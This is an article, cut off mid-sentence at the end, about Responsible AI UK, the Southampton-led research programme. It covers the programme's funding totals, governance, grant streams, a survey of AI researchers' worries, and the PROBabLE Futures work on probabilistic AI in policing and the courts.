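# Responsible AI UK (RAI UK): the national research programme led from Southampton

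## Origins in the TAS Hub, funding and governance

Responsible AI UK (RAI UK) is a British research programme on how to build, use and regulate artificial intelligence so that it benefits people and does not harm them. It does some research itself, but much of its work is dividing a good part of one large public grant into smaller grants for university teams around the country, and bringing those teams together with companies, charities and public bodies. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Southampton, has led the programme since it started on 1 May 2023.

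UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research funding in the UK, funds RAI UK. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds research in engineering and computer science, manages the award on behalf of the rest of UKRI. The award draws on UKRI's Technology Missions Fund, which supports technologies the government considers critical, including AI.

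### What the programme means by "responsible AI"

In *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, the call for applicants that led to RAI UK, UKRI left the winning team to define the term. It did name what it thought was missing: AI that reflects values such as fairness, protects privacy, limits unjust bias, makes sense to the people it affects and works reliably.

UKRI also wanted to distinguish responsible AI from an older term, responsible research and innovation (RRI). RRI means anticipating a technology's effects, and involving the people affected, while researchers are still developing it. It can apply to any discipline, from chemistry to computer science. Responsible AI is specific to AI and also covers what happens after the research ends, such as when a hospital or police force buys and uses a system.

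RAI UK states its aims broadly. In its guidance for applicants to its largest funding call, RAI UK (2023) wrote that it wanted to go beyond making the technology trustworthy, so that everyone whose life or livelihood AI affects can recognise its benefits and risks and help govern them. A year later the programme described its goal as general acceptance that AI must benefit everyone and must not unfairly disadvantage people. Neither statement is specific enough for an engineer to determine whether a particular diagnostic tool meets it. That may be deliberate, since RAI UK also asked applicants in the 2023 guidance which principles suit which sectors, and so treated the matter as a research question.

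Ramchurn bluntly excluded threats to humanity from the programme's purpose, saying in the University of Southampton's *UK plans to become AI powerhouse with £31million investment* (2023), "We don't need to fear artificial intelligence, it won't threaten humanity." This is a strong claim for a launch statement, and it fits the priorities he went on to list: the effects of AI on its users, their wellbeing and rights, and wider society.

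### What came over from the TAS Hub

RAI UK grew out of the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (TAS Hub), which Ramchurn directed. The Hub coordinated a £33 million UKRI programme, begun in 2020, on machines that act with some independence from people, such as robots and drones, and on what would make them trustworthy. Several colleagues moved with him to RAI UK or held posts in both. Joel Fischer, the Hub's research director, became RAI UK's first research chair. Kate Devlin, who ran the Hub's advocacy and engagement, became deputy chair for public engagement and policy, and Angela Westley, who had managed the Hub's operations, took over operations at RAI UK. *Vision to Reality*, RAI UK's annual report for 2023–24, lists Ramchurn, Fischer and Devlin with both their Hub and RAI UK titles, so the two bodies overlapped for a while.

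The Hub also commissioned and funded a series of projects in April 2023, a month before RAI UK's start date. They were intended to be under way when the new programme opened, shortening the usual wait between winning a grant and producing results. One of them, REGALS, studied legal advice from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The team examined whether members of the public would use such a model for advice in low-stakes legal matters, and then whether they would act on that advice. The second question is more important because the main risk lies in following bad advice. Legal professionals helped the team assess the quality of the advice.

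Another bridging project, TAS-GAIL, built a small robot that nods and blinks as a person talks to it. The team tested whether this behaviour leads people to trust the robot too much or tell it too much, then released the system as open source and published guidelines. The annual report describes both projects only briefly and does not give their test results, so it is better evidence of the continuity of people and questions between the two programmes than of what the Hub's last projects found.

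RAI UK also adopted methods from the Hub. A third bridging project collected the Hub's experience of RRI, ran workshops, and turned the material into guidance for other researchers. In 2023, Virginia Portillo, who coordinates RRI at RAI UK, and her colleagues published a deck of prompt cards for research teams. RAI UK gave the deck to its funded projects at a first-year event, where the teams spent an afternoon in small groups going through the cards, comparing the weak points of their projects and looking for remedies.

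RAI UK also inherited the sandpit, an EPSRC format in which researchers attend a residential workshop, form new teams and design projects for funding. RAI UK, citing its experience at the Hub, held its first sandpit in June 2024 with 27 researchers from across the programme.

The subject widened from autonomous machines to AI in general, which by 2023 meant language models and image generators as much as drones. The team's role also changed. UKRI complained in its call that its research councils had been funding responsible AI in a "piecemeal" way, and it wanted a single team to commission research, connect existing centres and advise government. It suggested splitting the initial money roughly equally between the leadership team with its own specified research, a flexible fund for research led by the consortium, and a second flexible fund for small competitions and network-building with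 others. Under that plan, about two thirds of the grant would not be tied to specific projects at the start, leaving the team much more to distribute than a conventional research hub has.

### The award, the two totals and the end date

Applications closed on 23 February 2023. UKRI sent them to an expert panel, planned interviews for two weeks after the panel met, and required the winner to have staff in place by 1 May. The public announcement came on 14 June 2023, during London Tech Week. According to UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*, £31 million of the £54 million was for the new consortium.

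King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* lists the programme's eight core universities as Southampton, King's, University College London, Queen's University Belfast, Nottingham, Cambridge, Glasgow and Swansea. Each of the UK's four nations has at least one member. King's put its own share of the funding at £5 million.

The total is harder to pin down than it should be, because two figures circulate. The launch announcements all give £31 million, while the 2023–24 annual report opens with £35 million. The call helps to explain both. UKRI offered up to £25 million "at 80% full economic cost". Full economic cost is the whole price of a piece of research, including overheads such as buildings and administration, and UKRI normally pays 80% of it and leaves the university to find the rest. If £25 million is 80%, then the full cost is

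£25 million ÷ 0.8 = £31.25 million,

which is very close to the published £31 million. So the headline figure may well include a share that the universities bear themselves, although UKRI and RAI UK both present it simply as public investment.

The £31 million figure is probably the total at launch, and the £35 million figure probably includes later additions. UKRI's call offered a further £5 million for the second year if UKRI approved the team's plans. The annual report also mentions extra UKRI money for two "satellite" projects, one on productivity and one on public voices in AI. The University of Southampton (2024) reported £650,000 for the productivity project, so the other project and any further top-ups would account for most of the £4 million gap. Comparisons with other programmes depend on whether their totals are also full costs.

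UKRI set the programme's dates as 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2028, which is four years and eleven months. Both UKRI and King's round this up to five years. The keystone projects, RAI UK's three largest grants, began on 1 May 2024 and could run for up to 47 months, to the end of March 2028, so the programme was still planning around its original end date a year in. A description of RAI UK as a four-year programme fits only these projects.

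UKRI fixed the programme's yearly funding at £4 million, then £6 million, then £5 million in each of the last three years. The team could not move money between the first two years, and UKRI planned a review in the second. The first two years were for building links across all of UKRI's disciplines, but because of where the money came from, UKRI intended funding in the last three to go mainly to research within EPSRC's remit. That condition is awkward for a programme that wants lawyers, artists and clinicians to work with computer scientists, though UKRI left open the possibility of relaxing it.

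### Who decides and who advises

Ramchurn is chief executive. Gina Neff, who studies the social effects of technology, is his deputy, and Matt Jones of Swansea University is chief operating officer. The Executive Management Team sets strategy and balances resources between the programme's five divisions, or "pillars". Each pillar then draws up its own detailed plans. The table uses the lists of office holders that RAI UK published in May and June 2026.

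| Body | What it does | Who heads it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Management Team | Sets strategy and balances the pillars | Tom Rodden, Nottingham |
| Research pillar | Runs the funding calls and looks after the projects | Bashar Nuseibeh, Open University |
| Skills pillar | Develops training in responsible AI | Muffy Calder, Glasgow |
| Public Engagement, Outreach and Policy pillar | Deals with the public and policymakers | Sana Khareghani, King's |
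| Equities pillar | Oversees RRI, equality and diversity | Elvira Perez Vallejos, Nottingham |
| Ecosystem Coordination pillar | Links RAI UK with other AI programmes | Jack Stilgoe, University College London (deputy chair; no chair listed) |
| Industry Advisory Board | Advises | Karen Mcluskie, Department for Business and Trade |
| International Ambassadors Council | Advises | Wendy Hall, Southampton |

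The leadership has been fairly stable. The main change came in July 2025, when Nuseibeh, a software engineering professor, took over the research pillar from Fischer. Fischer now leads the Cornerstone programme, a set of projects run by RAI UK's own early-career researchers. Aled Lloyd Owen has joined as chief of staff. Neff, who was at Cambridge when the programme began, now holds a chair at Queen Mary University of London, and Nuseibeh is at the Open University, so the senior team includes people from outside the original eight universities. In June 2026, RAI UK listed Damian Eke of Nottingham as the early-career researchers' representative on the committee that steers research.

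The two advisory bodies have no executive role. The Industry Advisory Board points out gaps in the field, comments on whether the work is useful outside universities, and makes introductions through its members' networks. RAI UK lists fourteen members, among them people from Meta, Google Cloud, BAE Systems, the venture capital firm Balderton and the government's defence laboratory. Some of these organisations build or sell the kind of system that RAI UK studies, which makes their knowledge useful but is also a reason to keep them out of grant decisions.

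UKRI's call required an independent advisory board that would meet at least every six months, include a UKRI appointee and have no members from the organisations that host the core leadership. The industry board does not quite fit this description. None of its listed members holds a UKRI post, and one of them, Sarah Sharples, the Department for Transport's chief scientific adviser, is also a professor at Nottingham. Either a separate board does this job or RAI UK and UKRI have agreed on a looser arrangement.

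The ambassadors' council started more slowly. The 2023–24 report already names Hall as its chair, but the next annual report (RAI UK, 2025) dates the launch to October 2025, almost halfway through the programme. Its members come from universities, governments, regulators, industry and civil society abroad, and people from China, Australia, the United States and India attended the first meeting. They wanted countries' AI rules to be compatible rather than identical, and called for joint testing and open data. They also proposed an international network, led by RAI UK, that would include the AI safety institutes. The council can recommend these measures, but carrying them out would need money and staff from elsewhere.

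UKRI keeps the strongest powers. Changes to the spending plan need its approval, and it can suspend the grant if progress reports are late or poor.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

RAI UK distributes public money to universities, including some that run the programme. The clearest published safeguards against conflicts of interest are in the 2023 guidance for the keystone call. Existing RAI UK investigators could not lead a keystone project or charge their time to it, but they could join as co-investigators or advisers. Holders of RAI UK's smaller grants were exempt, provided they explained what their additional time would contribute. No applicant could appear in more than one bid, and each university could submit only one full proposal.

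These rules stop the programme's leaders from paying for their own time out of the fund, but their universities can still win funding, and the programme can still have close ties to the projects it funds. For example, the 2023–24 report lists Aislinn Gomez Bergin of Nottingham as both an RAI UK researcher and a co-investigator on the keystone project about the limits of language models.

Selection also involved both RAI UK members and outsiders. Senior RAI UK figures and independent representatives sifted the first round of bids, outside experts in the field reviewed the full proposals, and a final panel of RAI UK members, outsiders and UKRI representatives chose the winners. The guidance has no specific rule on when a panel member must step aside, relying instead on UKRI's general principles of peer review. With eight universities at the core of a fairly small field, panel members were always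 likely to know some of the bidders. A published record of who withdrew from which decision would settle most doubts about conflicts of interest.

### Funding after March 2028

In February 2026 UKRI published its first AI strategy, committing £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years. UKRI calls AI its biggest single investment area for 2026 to 2030. One of the strategy's six priorities is "championing responsible and trustworthy AI". By 2031 UKRI wants demonstrably safe, fair and accountable AI systems in use in regulated sectors, and wants the UK to help lead on global standards. It plans to fund technical work on safety, explanation and bias, alongside research on the social aspects of deployment. It will also give the AI projects it funds tools and training for responsible development, which it may make compulsory "where appropriate".

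Some evidence suggests that this last measure has a purpose. In *Shaping responsible innovation through AI*, Chen, Acur and colleagues (2026) examined 3,287 UKRI-funded social science projects related to AI and found that concerns such as privacy, transparency and fairness were becoming more visible but remained unevenly embedded. RAI UK's advice has evidently not reached everyone UKRI funds, though many of those projects may have begun before RAI UK existed.

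The strategy is good news for responsible AI research but does not mention RAI UK. When UKRI announced it, its example of such research in practice was a group of fellows from a different scheme, Bridging Responsible AI Divides, whom the Arts and Humanities Research Council had placed in government departments and regulators. On 20 November 2026 RAI UK's homepage advertised events as far ahead as March 2027 but did not mention an extension or a successor. An extension looks unlikely because the 2023 terms rule one out except in circumstances covered by equality law. Anything after 31 March 2028 would need a new award. The most promising route to one is probably UKRI's plan to connect researchers, regulators and adopters of AI "in single funding programmes", which is close to the job it gave RAI UK in 2023.

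## Impact accelerator, international partnerships and other grants

Before awarding funding, RAI UK asked people what it should pay for. Between June and October 2023, it held town hall meetings in London, Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff, ran 22 roundtables, and spoke separately to companies and parts of government. In its first annual report, RAI UK drew three research themes from these consultations: which principles of responsible AI suit which sectors, how to limit AI's harms while keeping its benefits, and how law and regulation should work across borders.

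RAI UK says that the consultation directly influenced its funding calls. The dates support this for the keystone call, which opened on 30 November, after all four meetings. They support it less well for the impact accelerator call, which opened eleven days after the London meeting, and the international partnerships call, which opened before the other three meetings. The town halls were popular with academics who wanted to know how the programme would support them, so some of the people who helped choose the themes probably later applied for the funding. RAI UK held a town hall for non-academic partners only in March 2024, when the keystone competition was well under way.

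### Success rates and grant sizes

By mid-2024 the programme had 23 research projects, involving 28 UK universities and more than 150 partners outside academia.

| Stream | What it pays for | Projects | Call opened | Work began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact accelerator | Turning existing research into tools, standards or policy | 7 | 7 July 2023 | December 2023 |
| International partnership | Joint work with research organisations abroad | 11 | 31 July 2023 | February 2024 |
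| Satellite | Research on productivity and on public voices | 2 | Extra UKRI money | April 2024 |
| Keystone | Large multi-university research | 3 | 30 November 2023 | May 2024 |

RAI UK received more than 370 applications across its schemes, of which at most about 6% succeeded (23 ÷ 370). Success rates varied a lot between streams. Eleven of the 78 international partnership proposals won funding (14%). That leaves at least 292 applications for the seven impact accelerator and three keystone grants, or roughly one success in 29. The true rate may be a little higher, because the 370 could include bids for six skills grants that RAI UK awarded later. RAI UK takes the numbers as a sign of strong demand, which they are, but around 350 bids failed. Researchers from across the field supplied hundreds of peer reviews, and RAI UK says it picks its panels for a mix of disciplines, backgrounds, gender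 and seniority.

The size of the smaller grants has to be estimated by subtraction. RAI UK says it distributed £14.6 million through its calls in the first year, of which the keystone projects account for £10.5 million. If the remaining £4.1 million all went to the 18 impact accelerator and international projects, they averaged about £230,000 each. If it also covered the two satellite projects, the average falls to £150,000. Both figures are rough, but on either one, a single keystone grant is worth at least 15 times the average smaller grant.

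UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances* confirms that the programme's two published totals differ because £4 million was added later. The satellite projects received £1.4 million of this addition. UKRI describes the remaining £2.6 million as support for the keystone projects, but it also says that their £10.5 million came from the original award, so it is unclear how the £2.6 million was spent.

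### Impact accelerator projects

AIPAS aimed to help police forces account for the AI they use. Babak Akhgar's team at Sheffield Hallam University took an earlier set of accountability principles for justice agencies and adapted it to British policing. The team held sessions with specialists in areas such as forensics, counterterrorism and child sexual exploitation. These included a Delphi study, in which experts give their views over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The team also consulted the public across the UK. It used the results to produce 12 principles, step-by-step guidance for applying them, and a tool for assessing an AI system at every stage of its life.

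RAI UK (2025) reported that five forces were reviewing the guidance and that Abena Oppong-Asare, then a Cabinet Office minister, had started ministerial discussions about adopting it. This is good progress for a short project, but the five forces had not adopted the guidance, and RAI UK gave no example of a police decision that the tool had changed.

AI Equality by Design worked on the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. The Act leaves much of its technical detail to two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, so their standards will largely determine what compliance means in practice. Engineers write most technical standards, and Karen Yeung's team at the University of Birmingham feared that the AI Act standards would leave out protection against discrimination. Team members joined the drafting groups as representatives of Equinet, the network of Europe's public equality bodies.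 They also prepared toolkits for equality bodies and training in equality law for UK technology firms.

According to RAI UK, the team secured wording on fundamental rights in drafts covering risk management, quality management, trustworthiness and data governance. Other people also sit in the drafting groups, so the team's exact influence can't be known. RAI UK acknowledges that the wording may not survive into the published standards. If it does, this small grant could affect every company that sells high-risk AI in the EU.

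RAKE, led by Marina Jirotka at Oxford, worked with Kainos, a digital services firm with nearly 3,000 staff, to apply RRI in the company, according to RAI UK's *RAKE*. The team used Virginia Portillo and colleagues' RRI prompt cards. The deck has 16 cards, one for each combination of four activities (anticipate, reflect, engage, act) and four aspects of a project (purpose, product, people, process). Each card has questions and a suggested task.

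The trial lasted four months. The researchers first surveyed Kainos's delivery managers, who run software projects for clients, about their understanding of responsible innovation. After introductory workshops, the managers used the cards in their normal client work for eight weeks and reported back weekly. In a second survey, the researchers asked the managers how teams and clients had reacted and whether their own views had changed. Kainos then held internal workshops to fit the cards into its development process and began work on a software tool to guide its managers.

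The RAKE trial usefully showed that busy project managers will use the cards for two months and that one company liked them enough to carry on. It did not justify RAI UK's conclusion that RAKE "proves that responsible innovation enhances rather than hinders commercial development". The trial had no comparison group, RAI UK published neither survey's results, and Kainos's senior managers were keen on responsible innovation before the researchers arrived. Portillo was also on the team testing her own cards.

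The remaining four projects dealt with standards for AI that imitates empathy (AEGIS), speech technology for languages with few recordings or no written form (Amplify), advice on generative AI for small firms in the UK and Africa (RAISE), and AI tutoring (SAGE-RAI). AEGIS shows that it can be hard to attribute a result to a short grant. The 2025 report lists the 2024 publication of an international standard on emulated empathy among the project's achievements, but a year earlier RAI UK had described that standard as work AEGIS was building on. The project's new work is a follow-up standard for AI "partners" and assistants, which the team expected to publish in 2026.

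### International partnerships

RAI UK ran its international partnerships call in three cycles, which let teams with a project ready bid at once and gave those with only a promising contact abroad time to develop an idea. It wanted links between research centres that would outlast the grant, and accepted both new and existing relationships. The 78 proposals named possible partners in 45 countries. The 11 winners worked with organisations in 11 countries, including Chile and the Philippines.

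DOMINOS, a partnership between the University of York and the University of Toronto, studied how AI systems in hospitals and homes can adapt to unexpected events, such as a user's mistake or a change in their surroundings, while still respecting the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms of the people around them. These norms can clash. A care robot might have one rule to call for help after a fall and another to respect a person's wish to be left alone. Radu Calinescu's team built software that lets people write such rules in a precise form and checks them for problems before anyone deploys the robot. The team tried the method on systems for medical diagnosis, home assistance and environmental protection, and is now applying it to a robot for breast screening.

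The project's most visible honour is a distinguished paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering. The conference took place that April, two months after the grant began, so the team must have done most of the work for the paper before the RAI UK funding started. The award is therefore better evidence of RAI UK's judgement in choosing the team than of the grant's results.

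Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public was much less technical. Stuart Reeves of Nottingham and researchers in Sweden filmed delivery robots on British streets and self-driving shuttles in Sweden, then studied how passers-by dealt with them and how operators kept them running. Laboratory studies tend to miss this because their participants, unlike passers-by, have agreed to meet a robot. RAI UK's evidence that the project influenced policy is a citation by the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute. The institute was a partner in the project, so its citation is weaker evidence than one from an independent body would be.

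A third grant strengthened an existing link between the TAS Hub, RAI UK's predecessor, and Good Systems, a research programme at the University of Texas at Austin. It paid mainly for a workshop on robots in public places, held in Austin in March 2024, and a week-long residency in Derbyshire that July, where 15 people designed projects on fair access to health technology. The team included Kate Devlin and Joel Fischer, whose research pillar ran the funding call, so a record of who withdrew from the decision on this award would help.

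Outside the call, RAI UK also organised a four-day residential sandpit with the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. It was scheduled for September 2024 and planned for more than 30 mostly early-career researchers. One purpose was to find out what can go wrong in UK–India research partnerships before the two governments put more money into them. RAI UK later reported two joint research projects with the centre. These are probably TRAIS and a project on running AI off-grid, which both joined its portfolio after the sandpit.

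### Public Voices in AI

Diane Coyle's team at the Productivity Institute ran the smaller of the two satellite projects. The team studied what encourages organisations to adopt responsible AI and what discourages them, looking closely at policing and social care, and set out to build an open database of AI use across the economy.

Public Voices in AI received £750,000 to bring the views of ordinary people into AI research and policy. Helen Kennedy and Ros Williams of the University of Sheffield led it, with partners including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team reviewed more than 300 studies of public attitudes to see whose views researchers had collected and whose they had missed. It focused on the missing groups through community studies in Belfast, Southampton and Lambeth, and set aside up to £195,000 for four projects run by or with groups such as platform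 workers and migrants. A panel of members of the public advised the team throughout. The main products were a database of evidence and a framework, with a workbook, that helps AI teams decide how much power to give the people they consult.

The project also surveyed AI researchers, which has attracted more attention than any of its other work. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey. The team started with 43,325 AI papers posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and in the summer of 2024 emailed 99,516 of the papers' authors, chosen at random. Of these, 7,595 started the survey, a published response rate of 7.6%. After dropping unfinished surveys and those without recorded consent, the team analysed 4,260 responses, equal to 4.3% of the people invited.

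The researchers and the British public both put disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top of a list of possible harms. They differed more on benefits, with 87% of researchers thinking that AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, against 57% of the public in an earlier official survey. The project was about public voices, but UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning once a technology is in use and not while researchers are deciding what to build.

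The best-known result comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, the fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, came sixteenth with 3.4%.

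In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a December 2025 post on RAI UK's website, Karanam answered "Our survey suggests not" and called the result a corrective to media hype. The survey doesn't support a claim this strong, because someone whose biggest worry is misinformation may also think that AI has a serious chance of killing everyone.

The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. Together, the four categories total up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use, though some answers may appear in more than one category and not all of them concern catastrophe. Karanam concedes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story" and that a larger group worried about control of future AI.

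A 2023 survey by AI Impacts, which the organisation defends in its *FAQ*, gives a very different impression. The 2,778 respondents had published at six leading AI venues, and their median estimate of the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad was at least 5%. AI Impacts criticised the UCL team for its low response rate, for discarding a fifth of completed surveys and for not reporting efforts to reduce bias in who replied. AI Impacts' own survey had a response rate of 15%. The organisation paid people to take part and kept the invitation vague so that worried researchers would not be especially drawn to it. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

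O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as forecasters and hides their other concerns. The objection to the framing is fair, and AI Impacts itself regards the numbers as rough guesses. But the UCL group has its own leanings. Jack Stilgoe, a co-author, is a senior member of RAI UK, whose chief executive said at its launch that AI would not threaten humanity.

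Both results can be true, because one team asked what worries people most and the other asked how likely they think a disaster is. The UCL survey is good evidence that in mid-2024 few of the researchers who replied worried most about extinction, but it cannot show that they thought the risk was small. Their answers may also have changed since then, because AI has advanced so much.

### Early-career projects, start-ups and collaboration grants

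RAI UK's June 2024 sandpit led to Cornerstone projects on robots in care settings, on artists' views of AI and on making AI's output respect different cultures. The team on the artists' project, ART-I, gathered 36 responses from creative people and used them to plan an exhibition in Nottingham. Cornerstone researchers are reviewing the sandpit format after feedback that such intensive residential events exclude some people.

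Three enterprise fellowships, lasting 12 to 18 months, help academics turn research into a business. Zoe Kourtzi is developing a tool that predicts dementia early, Lars Kunze is building software that uses "black box" records from autonomous machines to explain accidents, and David Elizondo is using AI to detect damaged bananas and cut waste.

AIR26 is a broader start-up scheme. Researchers with an AI idea attended a two-day bootcamp in Winchester in September 2025, then pitched for places on a six-month programme. RAI UK's 2025 report shows 300 researchers narrowing to 50 at the bootcamp, 30 start-ups in the programme, 15 at a demonstration day and 7 launched with funding. These figures look like targets rather than results, since the programme had only just begun.

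In January 2026, RAI UK (2026) announced 11 collaboration grants worth close to £200,000 in total, or about £18,000 each. They cover AI engineering, skills, sustainability, and the costs and benefits of deployment. One team is working with two NHS trusts to evaluate software that listens to consultations and writes the clinical notes. Another is examining whether AI widens the gender pay gap. That project's reference number is CC00122, so if RAI UK numbered applications in order, at least 122 teams applied. A grant this small can pay for a few months of someone's time or a series of workshops, and it makes most sense where a larger project already exists, as at the NHS trusts.

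### Counting the outputs

By August 2025 RAI UK's community had recorded 157 publications, 36 influences on policy and 432 engagement activities in Researchfish, an online system in which grant holders report their own results to funders. These figures show how active the programme has been, but they are a much weaker measure of its effects, since an "influence on policy" might be anything from a citation in a partner's report to a change in the law.

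In November 2026 RAI UK listed 345 publications on its website. This is more than double the earlier figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the website counts differently. According to RAI UK, the list covers papers by its leadership team, funded projects and early-career researchers. It therefore includes a clinical study of robotic prostate surgery and a paper on stigma against East Asian people in Spain during the pandemic. It also includes policy briefs, several case studies from the same project and at least one paper that is listed twice.

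Grant holders reported £1.9 million in follow-on funding, meaning later grants that build on RAI UK's work, in Researchfish. The programme's leadership estimates £3 million, which covers "other research grants and activities" that it does not list. The lower figure is safer to quote, although some of the teams it covers would have won further grants without RAI UK's help.

An independent evaluator could test whether RAI UK's funding made a difference by comparing the teams it funded with those that narrowly missed out. RAI UK turned down around 350 applications in its first round of calls, many of them presumably good. If the funded teams went on to publish more, win more grants or change more policies, that would be much stronger evidence of the programme's effect than any total RAI UK has published so far.

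## The three keystone projects

In May 2024 RAI UK awarded £10.5 million to its three keystone projects, about £3.5 million each, for research on themes from its consultation. PROBabLE Futures examines AI in policing and the courts, PHAWM helps people with no AI training to audit AI systems, and AdSoLve tests language models for use in medicine and law.

### PROBabLE Futures

Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, leads PROBabLE Futures with colleagues from Glasgow, Northampton, Leicester, Newcastle and Cambridge. Northumbria's *PROBabLE Futures* gives the grant as £3.4 million, while a news release from the university gives £4.2 million. The higher figure is probably the full economic cost, since 80% of £4.2 million is about £3.4 million.

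Many AI tools that police use produce a probability, not a definite answer. In a statement UKRI published with the award, Oswald expressed concern that a tool takes its inputs from one part of the justice system but can change someone's life in another. Staff at later stages may not know how uncertain the original output was.

The numbers in this example are invented, except the 0.6 threshold, which comes from a test of the Metropolitan Police's software. A camera compares passing faces with a watchlist and sends an alert for any similarity score of 0.6 or more. One man scores 0.64. His score isn't the probability that he is the wanted person, which also depends on who else walks past. Suppose 20,000 people pass, and the software wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of them and correctly flags six wanted people. Two alerts are then false and six are true, so 6 ÷ 8 = 75% of alerts are right. If only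 one wanted person had passed and been flagged, 1 ÷ 3 = 33% of alerts would be right, although the man's score would be the same.

| Stage | What the record might say | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Camera software | Similarity 0.64, threshold 0.6 | How often alerts are wrong |
| Officer's screen | "Match" | The score |
| Officer's statement | "Facial recognition identified him" | Any possibility of error |
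| Prosecutor's file | "Identified at the scene" | That software made the identification |
| Probation risk form | "Present at the scene: yes" | Where the information came from |

An officer who checks the man's identity properly should end the chain at the second step. The danger is that everyone later in the chain assumes somebody has already checked.

*Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* (Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues, 2025) examines where such chains could form. It divides the justice system into eight stages, from community policing to probation, and records which AI tools appear at each. It sorts the tools by their inputs and outputs, and by whether they analyse material, combine data to make predictions or generate something new. For example, a transcription tool turns audio into text, which a summarising tool can then shorten. A more worrying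 chain would pick out hate speech topics from text and then use them to build profiles of offenders.

The team searched public documents and held 16 interviews and three follow-ups, speaking to nine officers from seven of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales. They found 58 tools, many used at several stages. There were 44 in community policing and offender management, 37 in intelligence and 43 in investigation, but only two at the charging stage, one at trial and none at sentencing. Taka and colleagues suggest the low numbers at the later stages may reflect greater caution near the courts. This distribution also means that AI is more likely to influence a court through police paperwork than through a tool the court has chosen.

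In June 2026 the project released an interactive map and an 88-page report led by Temitope Lawal, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (2026). The count had risen from 58 tools to 70, of which 27 were live and about 34 were on trial. The researchers had also had longer to look, so the increase doesn't measure how fast the number of tools grew. Cardoso (2026) confused live tools with trials in *Police use of AI*, a post for the campaign group Liberty, writing that the map showed over 70 tools "in use", more than twice the number that were live.

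Lawal's team found AI useful for transcription, redaction and crime analysis where forces had designed and tested it carefully. But the "human in the loop", a person who reviews the output and takes responsibility for it, was often a formality. Better accuracy can make this worse, because people stop checking a tool that is nearly always right and miss its rare mistakes. The report makes 26 recommendations, including independent national testing and compulsory public registers. According to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing* (2026), PoliceAI, a new national centre for AI in policing, had promised the first version of a public register for that autumn.

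Language models create different problems from face matching because they can add and remove facts. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 police tasks that such models could do within five years, such as drafting witness statements and searching video. It also identifies 17 risks and gives 42 examples of how these could make a weak case go ahead or a strong one collapse.

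In one real example, from a trial by Hertfordshire police, a tool added to a witness statement that a woman was "of average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. Even if police correct such a mistake, they should still list the faulty draft among the unused material in the case, and the defence could use it to suggest that the witness had changed their story. A model that tidies up several officers' statements could also make them so similar that the officers appear to have colluded. A model that removes swearing could delete the words that prove an offence.

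Calder and colleagues show convincingly that ordinary features of language models can have unusual consequences in court. They don't estimate how often any of these problems would occur, and people also make mistakes in statements. A police force deciding whether to buy a tool would need to compare the tool's errors with those of officers working from the same interviews. The evaluation of the Hertfordshire trial compared human and AI reports, but not from the same interviews.

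The team also wrote a Responsible AI Checklist for Policing with the National Police Chiefs' Council. According to RAI UK's *PROBabLE Futures*, the College of Policing has published it and all UK forces have received it. It has been distributed much more widely than the guidance from AIPAS, RAI UK's smaller policing project, had been. Forces now have two sets of RAI UK-funded advice on similar questions. A force delaying, changing or cancelling a purchase because of the checklist would be better evidence of its effect than wide distribution.

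### Mock trials and the Thompson case

Researchers in the UK can't ask real jurors what they said in the jury room, so mock trials are one of the few ways to study how jurors treat AI evidence. RAI UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) credits PROBabLE Futures with the first international collection of mock-trial studies on uncertain AI outputs. The team is now running its own studies. In June 2026 it brought experts together in Newcastle to discuss two criminal cases involving AI, and afterwards thought the technology might not be the main difficulty. Jones, Oswald and colleagues want to see whether explanations of AI that sound convincing in a laboratory remain convincing under cross-examination.

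The team has held the first trial, and the series continues into 2027. Northumbria University's *Pathbreaking mock trials to test how AI evidence affects justice* describes plans to cover Scottish courts as well as those of England and Wales. A few trials can show where lawyers and jurors misunderstand a probability, but to measure how much AI evidence changes verdicts, the team would need to run the same case many times with and without it.

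Oswald's team has also examined the real case of Shaun Thompson. In February 2024 police stopped him outside London Bridge station and told him he was wanted. Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, reports that Thompson had just finished a shift with a charity that steers teenagers away from knife crime. Live facial recognition had mistaken him for his brother, who was on a watchlist, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*.

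Thompson and Silkie Carlo, of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, asked the High Court to rule the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy unlawful, arguing that it left officers too much freedom to decide how to use the technology. In a judgment dated 21 April 2026 (High Court of Justice, *Press Summary*, 2026), the judges found the policy clear enough about whom police could look for, when and where. They contrasted it with Bridges, an earlier case in which the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's rules did not make clear who could be on a watchlist.

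The court did not rule on the stop itself. The Metropolitan Police had already replaced the policy in force at the time and paid Thompson a settlement. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point to five other matters that the judges mentioned but could not decide, because the claimants had not properly argued them:

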